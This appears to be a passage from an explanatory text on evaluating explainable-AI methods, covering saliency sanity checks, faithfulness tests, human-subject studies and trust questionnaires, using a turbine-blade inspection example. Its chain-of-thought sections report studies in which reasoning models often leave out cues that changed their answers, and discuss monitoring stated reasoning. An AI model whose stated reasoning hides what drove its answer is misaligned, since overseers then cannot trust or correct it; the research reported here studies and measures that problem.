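Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which highlights regions using one of the network's late layers. Guided backpropagation and a hybrid of it with GradCAM failed because their heat maps hardly changed however many layers the researchers scrambled. Adebayo and colleagues noticed that these heat maps resembled the output of an edge detector. An edge detector would find cracks in turbine blades quite well, because a crack is a dark edge. Inspectors would probably like its output, but it would highlight the crack on blade 47 whether the model used the crack, the glare or no particular feature.

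A companion test trains a second network on the same pictures with shuffled labels. This network can only memorise the answers, so an explanation of the relationship between pictures and labels should change. The explanations from guided backpropagation changed visibly, but they still highlighted most of each digit and would have looked reasonable to someone judging by eye.

Some methods pass or fail depending on how the tester compares the heat maps. Integrated gradients gives pixels positive or negative values. Scrambling the network disrupted the signs, so the correlation between the heat maps from before and after scrambling fell to about zero almost immediately. But many displays show only the size of each value, and without the signs the heat maps still looked like the original picture. Yeh and colleagues found the same when they scrambled only a network's final layer. For plain gradients,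 the correlation was 0.17 with the signs and 0.57 without them.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the failures, arguing that the check's result depends on the pictures as well as the method. If a picture contains a single object on a plain background, a trained network and a scrambled one may both respond to the object because there is little else in the picture. The paper uses pictures with more than one object and trains different models to use different objects. Guided backpropagation passed on these tasks, so the check gave no reason to prefer plain gradients.

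Passing the check is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A method that drew a random pattern for each new model would pass, because its pattern for the scrambled model would differ from its pattern for the original model. The check is useful for rejecting methods, provided the photographs contain several things a model could respond to.

### When methods and tests disagree

Teams often run several attribution methods on the same output and hope the results agree. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who use such methods at work. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The data scientists judged disagreement mainly by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each feature counted for or against the prediction.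 All but one thought the methods' scores could not be compared, because each method calculates something different.

Krishna and colleagues turned these judgements into measures. The simplest is

feature agreement = (number of features in both top-k lists) / k.

*Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) compares two popular explanation methods on models of credit risk. LIME fits a small linear model to the outputs for altered copies of an input. SHAP divides the output among the features according to each one's average contribution. Their top-ten lists for the models' overall behaviour shared eight features, so feature agreement was 0.8. The methods agreed much less on the order of those eight. Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, was 0.43. Without ties, this means the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs of features in the same order. With so few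 features, this much agreement could easily be chance (p = 0.18). LIME's top feature, whether the borrower owned a home outright, came eleventh in SHAP's list.

Two methods can disagree and both be correct, as saliency and gradient times input were when they ranked a and b differently in the small model. Agreement is also weak evidence that the methods are right, because two methods that both respond to edges would agree about blade 47. In practice, people do not know what to do when explanations conflict. When Krishna and colleagues showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists, in 86% of responses the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose.

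Faithfulness tests would be the natural way to settle these conflicts, but they conflict too. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity and two other common tests can each rank a pair of explanations in the opposite order to the others. The other two apply to explanations that simply name some of the inputs:

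- sufficiency = f(x) − f(the named inputs alone), where lower is better
- comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(everything except the named inputs), where higher is better

Suppose a score adds 0.6 if a photograph shows a crack, glare or both, and 0.4 if it shows a dark edge. A photograph with all three features scores 1.0. One explanation names the crack and another names the dark edge.

| Explanation | Score with only this | Sufficiency | Score without this | Comprehensiveness |
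|---|---|---|---|---|
| The crack | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| The dark edge | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The crack ranks higher on sufficiency because it produces more of the score by itself, but the edge ranks higher on comprehensiveness because nothing makes up for its removal, whereas the glare makes up for a missing crack.

Shanklin and colleagues argue that neither test is mistaken. The requirement that an explanation accurately represent the model does not settle which changes to examine, which responses count in the explanation's favour, or how to combine them. The tester has to justify these choices by the explanation's purpose. They apply this to the notices in which American lenders must state their principal reasons for refusing credit. The notice's purpose and format support some of the choices in one bank's proposed procedure for selecting reasons but leave others unresolved. In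 the workshop, an engineer who wants to know what would remove a false flag should use the comprehensiveness test, while sufficiency is more useful to an inspector checking whether the highlighted region is enough to justify a flag.

### Testing the tests

Another approach is to evaluate the faithfulness tests themselves. Hedström, Bommer and colleagues (2023), in *The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI*, begin with a small demonstration in which two faithfulness tests scored the same three attribution methods. Plain gradients came first in one and last in the other. There is no known correct explanation of a neural network against which to check the two results.

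Their tool, MetaQuantus, therefore checks how a test's score responds to changes in the photograph or the model, since the effects of these changes on the model's output can be observed. The score should barely change after a minor alteration that leaves the model's prediction the same, such as adding faint noise to the photograph, but it should change clearly after a disruptive one, such as scrambling the model. A deletion test that gave 0.30 for blade 47, 0.70 after faint noise was added, and 0.31 for a scrambled model would fail both checks.

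Hedström and colleagues say that MetaQuantus measures a test's reliability, not its validity. A faithfulness test could be stable under noise, respond strongly to scrambling, and still measure something else, such as how easily strange pictures confuse the model. MetaQuantus can help the workshop discard erratic tests or choose settings such as the baseline, but it cannot show that a test measures faithfulness.

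Building a model whose predictions have a known cause comes closer to providing a correct answer to check an explanation against, as Yeh and colleagues did with their pictures and captions. The workshop could put a small sticker in every training photograph of a cracked blade, train a copy of the model, and check whether the heat map highlights the sticker. The engineers would first have to confirm that the copy relies on the sticker, for example by adding it to pictures of sound blades. Hedström and colleagues warn that even in artificial data sets, a model may use different features from the ones people planted.

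### Planting a cue for a language model

Suppose the workshop adds a language model that reads each blade's inspection record, writes out its reasoning, and recommends repair or return to service. The written reasoning is the explanation. It does not assign a number to each input, so infidelity cannot be calculated, but a planted cause can still be used to test whether the explanation is faithful.

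Researchers call this a hint test. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer. They then ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a remark that an expert favours option C. They keep only the cases in which the model switches to the suggested answer, because there the cue probably made the difference. Finally they count how often the reasoning mentions it:

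mention rate = (switches where the reasoning mentions the cue) / (all switches to the suggested answer).

Some switches would have happened without the cue, because a language model can give different answers to the same question. Suppose 1,000 questions have four options each, and the model switches to the suggested option 200 times and to one of the two remaining options 40 times. Random switching accounts for about 20 cases per option, so the cue probably caused about 180 of the 200 switches. If the reasoning mentions the cue in 60 of the 200 cases, the mention rate is 30% before the correction and 33% after it.

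The test has an advantage over deletion because the altered input is ordinary text, not a picture full of grey squares. But it covers only the cues the researchers thought of, and someone has to decide what counts as mentioning a cue.

### What the hint tests have found

*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin, Michael and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of faithfulness on GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one variant, the correct answer to every example in the prompt was option A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, but their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. Both models are now outdated, and neither was trained, as later models are, to reason at length before answering.

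Reasoning models do better but still often omit what influenced their answers. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, tested models with six kinds of cue, including a user's opinion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. When a cue changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Both rates were lower on a harder set of questions. Reasoning that left out the cue also tended to be longer, so length does not indicate completeness.

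Results from 2026 vary much more. In *Lie to Me* (2026), Young applied six kinds of cue to 12 reasoning models, using 498 questions. The rate at which models mentioned the cue ranged from about 40% for Seed-1.6-Flash to about 90% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The rate also varied by type of cue, and the models mentioned a user's opinion in 54% of the relevant cases.

A companion paper by Young, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows that part of the variation comes from the scoring. Young used three methods to judge whether about 10,000 pieces of reasoning acknowledged a cue that had changed the answer. A keyword search gave an overall acknowledgement rate of 74%, keywords combined with language models gave 83%, and a separate language model acting as judge gave 70%. The ranking of the models also changed, with one falling from first to seventh. The scoring method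 therefore affects the results much as the choice of baseline does in a deletion test, and acknowledgement rates from different studies are not directly comparable.

The rest of the reasoning can still be useful when the mention rate is low. A model can easily follow a remark about an expert's opinion without writing anything down. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried cues that a model could use only after several steps of work. The reasoning nearly always showed that work. If the workshop's language model has to calculate how many flights a blade has left, its written steps are probably a good guide to how it got the number. They are a poorer guide to whether a senior inspector's note influenced the recommendation.

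*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tests models without a planted cue, using pairs of questions such as whether X is larger than Y and whether Y is larger than X. If a model answers yes to both and gives a plausible argument each time, at least one of those arguments probably did not determine its answer. This happened in 13% of pairs for GPT-4o mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length. The 0.04% figure is compatible with the same model's 25% mention rate in the hint test, because the pairs measure how often inconsistency appears in ordinary questions, while the hint test covers only cases where a cue has already changed the answer.

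### What developers say about relying on stated reasoning

Developers now mostly ask whether someone reading a model's stated reasoning can detect the behaviour they are worried about, a property they call monitorability. This is a more modest standard than requiring the reasoning to report everything that influenced an answer. An incomplete account can meet it if it reveals the behaviour in question. If the workshop wants to know whether its language model is ignoring the 2 mm repair limit, the reasoning only has to show that.

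In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), researchers from several organisations, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, jointly describe stated reasoning as valuable but imperfect evidence that future training methods could weaken. They recommend that developers measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and deploy a model. OpenAI later published 13 evaluations in *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2025). It found that most leading reasoning models could be monitored fairly well, though not perfectly, and that longer reasoning generally made monitoring easier. These are mostly developers' assessments of their own models.

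Barez and colleagues treat self-interpreting models as a separate line of research and set out procedures for validating what these models report. The workshop would need to repeat its own hint test, with cues from real inspection records, whenever the supplier updated the language model. If a senior inspector's note often changes the recommendation but rarely appears in the reasoning, the workshop could remove the note from the record before the model reads it.

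## How is it measured whether people understand the system?

An inspector who sees a faithful heat map for blade 47 might mistake the highlighted glare for damage. Faithfulness tests cannot detect this mistake because they do not involve inspectors.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three kinds of evaluation:

- Application-grounded evaluation observes real users doing real tasks. The workshop would have its inspectors work through ordinary batches of blades with and without heat maps, and count the cracks they missed.
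- Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task. Members of the public might look at photographs on a website and guess which ones the system flagged.
- Functionally grounded evaluation uses no people. A computer calculates a proxy measure, such as the number of leaves in a decision tree.

Testing explanations on real tasks gives the strongest evidence but takes up experts' time. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the system's explanations with ones written by people, such as a senior inspector's note beside each flag. They consider evaluation without people most appropriate once experiments with people have shown that the proxy matters. Lage and colleagues provided some such evidence for the number of rules, finding that each extra line slowed people down. But in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) complain that most published evaluations still use proxies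 that rarely reflect how useful an explanation is.

### Questionnaires, mental models and performance

Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *Metrics for Explainable AI*, propose a set of measures for tests with people. They assume a chain of effects. Good explanations satisfy users and help them form an accurate mental model, which is a person's own understanding of how the system works. An accurate mental model then leads to appropriate trust and better performance. If the chain held, a cheap measurement of the first link would predict the last. The set includes a trust scale as well as these four measures:

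| Measure | Who takes part | What they do | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | Researchers who did not build the system | Answer yes or no to seven statements about the explanation | Number of yes answers |
| Satisfaction | Users who have worked with the system | Rate their agreement with seven statements from 1 to 5 | Average or total rating |
| Mental model | Users, during or after the work | Predict, describe or draw what the system does | Match with what the system really does |
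| Performance | Users together with the system | Do the job | For the workshop, missed cracks and sound blades sent for repair |

The two questionnaires have nearly the same wording. Both include items on whether the explanation is detailed enough, seems complete and shows how accurate the system is. The goodness checklist is meant to assess the explanation by itself, but its first item is whether the explanation "helps me understand" the tool. A computer scientist's agreement with that item is little evidence that the explanation would help an inspector understand the tool.

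*Measures for explainable AI* (2023), an updated version of the set, lists about a dozen ways to measure a mental model. In a nearest-neighbour task, participants choose the description closest to their own belief. The workshop could offer "it looks for thin dark lines", "it looks for bright patches near the edge" and two other descriptions, then count how many inspectors choose the bright patches. This is quick, but people can overestimate how well they understand a complex system. Asking inspectors to think aloud while they work gives much richer information, but someone has to transcribe and analyse hours of speech. In a glitch detector task, engineers plant errors in a description of the system, and participants try to find them.

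### Predicting the output, or the effect of a change

Prediction tasks are easier to score because the correct answer is whatever the system does, even when the system is wrong. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. The contract's acceptance test with 60 inspectors is a version of forward simulation.

In counterfactual simulation, people see an input, its output and an explanation, and then consider a change to the input. In Doshi-Velez and Kim's version, participants say what would have to change to produce a desired output. In *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020), the tester makes the change and participants predict the new output, which is easier to score. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies the same procedure to explanations of language models.

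Blade 47 would make a good counterfactual test. An engineer tells the inspector that the system flagged the photograph and shows the original heat map, which highlights the crack. The engineer then asks whether the system would still flag the blade if someone painted the crack out of the photograph, and whether it would if someone painted out the glare instead. The correct answers are yes and no, because the score came from the glare, but an inspector who believes the heat map will get both wrong.

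In forward simulation, showing people the explanation can give away the answer. The blade system shows a heat map only when it flags a blade, so anyone who saw a heat map for a test photograph would know the verdict. The contract avoids this by letting inspectors study heat maps only for past photographs. In the counterfactual test, the explanation is for the original photograph, so it does not directly reveal the new verdict.

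### The gain from an explanation

People can often predict a system without any explanation, so the usual measure of an explanation's effect is

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it.

Suppose 30 inspectors study past photographs and verdicts with heat maps, and another 30 study the same material without heat maps. Each inspector then predicts the system's verdict on 20 new photographs, 15 of which the crack model judges correctly. The table shows the average number of correct predictions per inspector.

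| Photographs | Without heat maps | With heat maps | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 that the model judges correctly | 13.5 (90%) | 13.5 (90%) | 0 points |
| 5 that the model gets wrong | 1.5 (30%) | 3.5 (70%) | 40 points |
| All 20 | 15 (75%) | 17 (85%) | 10 points |

The heat maps help inspectors predict the model's verdicts only when the model is wrong, because inspectors can predict its correct verdicts by judging the blades themselves. If the engineers had tested only photographs that the model judges correctly, they would have concluded that the heat maps were useless.

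If inspectors' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points in each group, the gain has a standard error of 10 × √(1/30 + 1/30), or about 2.6 points, and a 95% confidence interval of about 5 to 15 points. A misleading explanation, such as the original heat map for blade 47, can make the gain negative.

*Evaluating Explainable AI* measured each person's accuracy before and after giving them explanations. This design needs fewer people, but practice may raise the second score, so a comparison group that does both rounds without explanations helps. Across more than 2,100 responses, LIME improved both kinds of prediction for a model that used tabular data.

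Labarta, Kulicheva and colleagues (2024) used a related task for images in *Study on the Helpfulness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*. They showed 139 people photographs with the correct label and one explanation, and asked whether an image network had classified each photograph correctly. Guessing would give 50%. People were right 60% of the time with the best heat maps, from GradCAM, 53% with the worst, and 70% with a plain display of the network's confidence scores.

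People made different kinds of errors with the two heat maps, which the overall accuracy does not show. With GradCAM, they recognised 78% of the network's correct answers but only about 42% of its mistakes. With SHAP, they recognised 34% of the correct answers and 78% of the mistakes. GradCAM seems to have made people more trusting and SHAP more suspicious, without making either group much better at telling correct answers from mistakes. Both networks in the study are more than ten years old. Labarta and colleagues compared the results with guessing, not with the results of people who saw no explanation, so the figures do not show how much the heat maps helped.

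### Satisfaction with an empty explanation

A satisfaction questionnaire is much easier to run than a prediction test, but there is little evidence that it can detect a bad explanation. Hoffman and colleagues asked 35 people at a meeting of explainable-AI researchers which statements were essential or useful for measuring satisfaction. Eight volunteers then rated good and bad explanations of technology such as cruise control. The good ones averaged 42.75 and the bad ones 30.00, but with so few raters the difference was not statistically significant. The bad explanations were also easy to mark down, because they were sparse and contained irrelevant details and false statements.

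A placebic explanation is harder to spot because it has the form of a reason but no content. The idea goes back to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, who found that people accept uninformative excuses for small inconveniences. Shymanski, Brue and Sen (*Beyond Satisfaction*, 2025) tested whether satisfaction ratings can be used to distinguish placebic explanations from useful ones.

The researchers recruited 189 people in the United States online and divided them into three groups of 63. Participants chose the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the American state pension, to receive the most money. Everyone practised on ten scenarios and saw the best answer after each. One group received no explanations. Another received placebic explanations, such as a statement that claiming at 70 would pay this person the most in the long run. The third received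 what the researchers call actionable explanations, such as a statement that this person would live a long time and should therefore wait for larger monthly payments. All three groups then answered ten new scenarios without help.

The average error in the test was 2.52 years with actionable explanations, 3.05 with placebic ones and 2.87 with none. The actionable group did significantly better than the placebic group, which did no better than the group given no explanations. Yet the two groups given explanations were equally satisfied with the AI agent, to within half a point on a seven-point scale. Satisfaction was also almost uncorrelated with a person's error (r = −0.07).

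Only one of the three statements behind the satisfaction score mentioned explanations. The other two were about enjoying the agent or the collaboration. On separate statements about whether the explanations had helped, the two groups did not differ significantly, but they were not shown to be equivalent either. People who gave higher ratings on those statements made somewhat smaller errors (r = −0.32). Shymanski and colleagues think people rate explanations higher when they have done well, regardless of how good the explanations are. The test measured how well people had learned the task, and nobody had to predict what a model would do.

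*Evaluating Explainable AI* did test how well people could predict a model's behavior, and its results support the same conclusion. People's ratings of explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test. Explanations that combined several methods were among the highest rated but did not clearly improve prediction. The workshop can use satisfaction ratings to find out whether inspectors will put up with the heat maps, but it should not treat the ratings as evidence that inspectors understand the system.

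### Feeling able to predict the system

Satisfaction may be a weak proxy for understanding because the two are only distantly related. A questionnaire about prediction might work better. Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) developed one in *Perceived System Predictability* to measure how well people feel they can predict a system's behaviour.

The initial 60 statements drew on interviews with 40 online workers and on theories of uncertainty. Six experts rated each statement for relevance and clarity. Another 25 online workers put the statements into their own words and explained their answers, which exposed ambiguous wording. Twelve statements remained. Two hundred people then each used them to rate one of five versions of an imaginary program that sorted coloured shapes into two classes. The versions differed in how many examples people saw and how consistent the program was.

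Schuff and colleagues kept six statements, two for each aspect of predictability: whether people have seen enough of the system, whether its behaviour has a consistent pattern and understandable reasons, and whether it is predictable overall. The score is the average agreement on a scale from 1 to 7. Answers to the six statements were highly consistent with one another (Cronbach's alpha was 0.96, where 1 is the maximum). Scores differed between the five versions of the program, as they should, though only six of the ten pairs of versions differed significantly.

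The second study compared this feeling with how well people could predict a program's output. Another 200 people saw 20 examples from a simple program that classified restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. They then predicted its output for new sentences and filled in the questionnaire. The correlation between perceived predictability and correct predictions was 0.05, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

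The two measures also responded to different changes. Adding random noise to the word scores made predictions worse, but people did not feel less able to predict. Showing the importance of each word as a heat map instead of a bar chart made the program seem more predictable but did not improve predictions. In a statistical model that adjusted for trust, time taken and other factors, people who felt more able to predict made moderately better predictions. The simple correlation matters more to the workshop, which would have only the questionnaire scores.

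Schuff and colleagues suspect that people relied on their own sense of whether a review was positive and mistook this for knowledge of the program. People in the first study may have noticed the inconsistency because they had no prior opinion about which class an orange triangle belongs to. Inspectors can judge a crack for themselves, so they could make the same mistake as the readers of reviews. The workshop could still use the questionnaire alongside a prediction test. An inspector who averages 6 out of 7 on the questionnaire but correctly predicts only 9 of 20 verdicts needs more training.

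### Language models as participants

Because tests with people are slow and expensive, researchers increasingly use language models instead. *From Plots to Words* (Keleşoğlu, Sobczak and Domańska, 2026) presents text explanations of forecasts that could particularly help blind users, who cannot read the usual charts. A language model rated the most detailed version up to 32% higher than the simplest. No blind users took part, and Keleşoğlu and colleagues call testing with them the essential next step.

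In that study the language model judged explanations. Language models can also act as participants and do the prediction task themselves. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) repeated one user study with seven language models and reproduced most of its conclusions. *ConSim* (2025) uses language models as participants in large simulation tests, but states that they do not replace studies with real people.

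Kenny and colleagues extended the approach to 14 models and five earlier studies with people. They compare only rankings, because a language model can score much higher or lower than people and still put explanations in the right order. If h is people's average score with an explanation and e is the language model's average minus h, the model is certain to rank explanations A and B correctly when

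|e_A − e_B| < |h_A − h_B|.

In one of the five studies, people learned to estimate blood alcohol levels. They were right 63.6% of the time after counterfactual explanations and 61.4% after causal ones, a gap of 2.2 points. A language model that scored 20 points too high with both types would still rank them correctly, but one that scored 17 points too high with counterfactual explanations and 20 too high with causal ones would reverse the order. Language models are therefore least reliable when people score about the same with both explanations, and teams often need a test most in those cases.

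The results fit this analysis. In a study where people used explanations to improve a model, 12 of the 14 language models ranked the three kinds of explanation in an order that correlated positively with people's, but only five did so clearly. With three kinds to rank, half of all random orders would also correlate positively.

Even a correct ranking would not show whether at least 80% of trained inspectors can predict the system, which is the workshop's question. Kenny and colleagues note that running a model repeatedly does not show that it reproduces the differences between people. Sixty runs of a language model would not represent the one inspector in five who finds heat maps confusing. The model also doesn't face the inspectors' working conditions, such as having four seconds to decide on a night shift.

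### Language models as judges

Language models do best as judges when the question has an answer that someone can check. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) tested three of them on explanations of why a system had refused a request. The researchers already knew which changes would get each request allowed. They scored the judges by AUROC, the probability that a judge rates a randomly chosen valid explanation above an invalid one, with ties counting as half. GPT-6 Luna scored 0.97, Gemma-4-31B 0.92 and Qwen3.8-27B 0.67, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Even Luna's ratings of overall quality separated valid from invalid explanations less well when it had not first answered the question about outcomes (0.89 instead of 0.94).

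Language models' judgments match people's less reliably on matters of taste or expertise. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026), the models' judgments largely matched those of 12 people on whether explanations of software failures covered the cause and what to do about it. But the models rated about 90% of the explanations as brief enough, while the people rated 58% that way. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models' judgments mostly showed only fair agreement with a legal expert's. The test covered just 30 documents, and the models' judgments of the same document often differed.

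*XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence for using language models as judges. GPT-5.4 rated thousands of explanations on eight qualities, including clarity and faithfulness, while playing a developer, data scientist, manager or end user. Its ratings correlated fairly strongly with those of 48 people (ρ = 0.69), but the people rated only six explanations, all for the same telephone customer.

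The faithfulness ratings were much less convincing. For SHAP and LIME, they barely correlated with the results of a deletion test, and the slight correlation was in the wrong direction (ρ = −0.13). This is unsurprising, because the judge was given a description of the task, the prediction and the explanation but could not run the model. It could not have detected that blade 47's score came from the glare.

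Matching people's ratings is also a low standard when those ratings are a poor measure of understanding. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), both people and language models rated longer explanations higher. A language model that imitates people well may also rate placebic explanations as highly as they do.

Kenny and colleagues recommend using language models to supplement user tests. The workshop could narrow ten heat-map designs to two by asking a language model counterfactual questions, after its engineers have checked the correct answers by rerunning the crack model. The workshop would then test those two designs on inspectors.

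## What do trust questionnaires measure?

Trust is an attitude, so researchers usually measure it by asking people. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use a questionnaire. The workshop could give its inspectors a questionnaire before and after changing the heat maps.

### What people judge when they decide to trust

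Most of this research uses Lee and See's 2004 definition of trust. They proposed that people base their trust in automation on its performance (what it does), its process (how it works) and its purpose (why someone developed it). An inspector might consider how many cracks the blade system finds, whether it responds to cracks or to glare, and whether management bought it to help inspectors or to replace them.

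An explanation mainly affects the judgement about process. For example, a heat map that highlights glare shows the inspector how the model reached its score. But explanations can also affect the other two judgements. A note that the model misses cracks on dull blades gives information about performance, and a statement of what the developers built the model to do gives information about purpose.

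Lee and See use the term "calibration" for the match between a person's trust and the system's trustworthiness. Too much trust leads to misuse, such as accepting incorrect flags, and too little leads to disuse, such as ignoring correct ones. *Measures for explainable AI* objects that this treats trust as a single state moving towards one ideal value. For example, an inspector may be right to trust the model to find cracks on shiny blades and to distrust it on dull ones.

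### Four questionnaires

The most widely used questionnaire dates from the 1990s. Jian, Bisantz and colleagues wanted to base it on what people mean by trust, because earlier questionnaires had followed each researcher's own theory (*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems*, 1998). With the help of seven graduate students of linguistics or English, they drew up a list of 96 words. Next, 120 people rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people rated the similarity of each pair of the 30 most relevant words, 435 pairs in all. Only ten of these people did so with machines in mind.

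Jian and colleagues grouped the words that people found similar and turned the groups into 12 statements, such as "I am confident in the system" and "The system is deceptive". Respondents rate each statement from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). *Trust in Automation* (2025), an expert review in the HRI Scale Database of questionnaires for human-robot interaction, points out that the researchers tested the words. It is unclear whether they ever tested the statements, and the reviewers found no report of a validity test.

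Moritz Körber's questionnaire has 19 items in six groups. Three groups correspond roughly to Lee and See's bases of trust: reliability and competence, understanding and predictability, and the intentions of the developers. The other three cover familiarity with similar systems, general readiness to trust, and trust itself. One item on understanding is about whether the person could tell why things happened.

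The HRI Scale Database's *Trust in Automation (TiA)* (2025) gives this questionnaire 62% on its checklist. The reviewers credit Körber with defining trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to the system's actions, but they don't think the final items capture that definition. An average over all 19 items would also mix trust with its possible causes. An inspector who distrusts the blade system but knows several similar ones would score higher because of that familiarity.

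The Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) comes from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government. It has nine items, four on the user's understanding of the system (for example, of its limitations) and five on the system's performance (for example, whether it performs consistently). *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) reports that earlier research had validated the test within the defence community and in some civilian scenarios.

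Separate scores for understanding and performance are useful when a team changes an explanation. Suppose the workshop replaces a misleading heat map with one that correctly highlights glare. Inspectors' average score for understanding rises from 3.5 to 5.5, but their average rating of the system's performance falls from 5.5 to 4.5 because they now know what the model responds to. The average over all nine items rises from 4.6 to 4.9. Someone who saw only this average would report that trust had gone up and miss the drop in the performance rating.

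The scale in *Measures for explainable AI* has eight items, rated from 1 to 5, most of them adapted from older questionnaires. One is "I am wary of the [tool]", which comes partly from Jian and colleagues. Another is that the tool is very reliable and the user can count on it to be correct all the time. An inspector who knows that the system is right 95% of the time should disagree with that item, even if their trust is well founded. The paper presents the scale as a measure of trust in machine-generated explanations, but none of the eight items mentions an explanation. It also cites the reliability of the older questionnaires as support for the scale, but that reliability doesn't necessarily carry over to a new selection of their items.

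The four questionnaires cover Lee and See's three bases unevenly:

| Questionnaire | Items | Performance | Process | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jian and colleagues | 12 | Dependable | Not directly | Deceptive |
| Körber | 19 | Reliability and competence | Understanding and predictability | Developers' intentions |
| TOAST | 9 | Five items | Four items | Not directly |
| *Measures for explainable AI* | 8 | Very reliable | Predictable outputs | Not directly |

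Körber's questionnaire and TOAST are the better choices for testing explanations because they score understanding separately. That score is still only the inspector's opinion of their own understanding, which can differ from their actual understanding. Schuff and colleagues found that explanations changed how predictable a program seemed to people but not how well they predicted it.

### Internal consistency

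Researchers usually begin by checking internal consistency, which is how closely the answers to different items go together. The common measure is Cronbach's alpha. If a questionnaire has k items, and the average correlation between pairs of items is r (after reversing the negative ones), its standardised form is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

Cronbach's alpha rises with the number of items as well as with the correlation between them. With an average inter-item correlation of 0.5, three items give an alpha of 0.75 and twelve give 0.92.

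A high alpha does not show that a questionnaire measures only one thing. Suppose seven items on trust correlate with one another at 0.7, five items on distrust correlate with one another at 0.6, and each trust item correlates with each distrust item at 0.2. The average over all 66 pairs is 0.42, which gives an alpha of 0.90. Most researchers would call that excellent, although the items clearly form two groups.

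High internal consistency does not show that a trust questionnaire is valid. If a workshop asked inspectors twelve questions about how modern the system's screen looks, the answers would probably be highly consistent, but they would not measure trust.

### Whether trust and distrust are two ends of one scale

Seven items in Jian and colleagues' questionnaire express trust and five express distrust. The researchers treated trust and distrust as opposites because words' ratings for the two had a correlation of about −0.95. But this correlation is across words, and different people gave the two sets of ratings. It shows that the terms have opposite meanings, but leaves open whether a person can trust a system in some ways and distrust it in others.

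Scharowski and colleagues tested the questionnaire for use with AI on 1,485 people in the United States. Each person watched one video of a self-driving car and one of a chatbot. The AI worked well in one video and failed in the other, either by seeming not to slow down for a pedestrian or by giving wrong answers, such as saying that 50 is bigger than 5,000.

They then used factor analysis to check how many underlying quantities are needed to account for the correlations between items. The first two measures in the table show how far a proposed structure departs from the data, so lower values are better for those two, while higher values are better for the third.

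| Measure of fit | Acceptable value | One factor | Two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSEA | below 0.06 | 0.157 | 0.103 |
| SRMR | 0.08 or lower | 0.085 | 0.051 |
| CFI | 0.95 or higher | 0.887 | 0.952 |

A single factor fails all three criteria. Separate factors for trust and distrust pass two but clearly fail the first, so two factors are a better description, though not a very good one. Scharowski and colleagues recommend reporting two separate scores.

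The choice matters because a combined score can hide large differences. Suppose an experienced inspector has seen the blade system do well on shiny blades and badly on dull ones, and averages 6 on the trust items and 6 on the distrust items. A new inspector with little basis for either averages 3 and 2. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all twelve gives 4.33 for the first and 4.25 for the second. These scores are nearly the same, even though the experienced inspector needs better results on dull blades and the new one needs more time with the system.

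The two factors may, however, reflect how people respond to negative wording. The distrust items are all worded negatively and the trust items positively, and some people answer negative statements differently whatever the topic. Scharowski and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that theory supports separating trust from distrust. They also found that pleasant feelings were moderately related to trust but only weakly related to distrust, which is harder to explain if trust and distrust are exact opposites.

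Their videos were poorly suited to settling the question. Each AI system either worked or failed throughout, so few viewers had reason to feel strong trust and strong distrust at once. A better test would show a system that is good at one task and bad at another, and include negative statements about trust, such as "I have no confidence in the system".

### Changes to wording and order

Scharowski and colleagues replaced "the system" with "the AI" in every item. They cite an estimate that more than half of publications modify the questionnaires they use, and few researchers then check the new version. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which covers studies that used Jian and colleagues' questionnaire, warns that altering the questionnaire's components can easily invalidate it. The workshop might want to delete "deceptive", an odd word for a camera and an image model,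 but its scores would then no longer be comparable with those from other studies.

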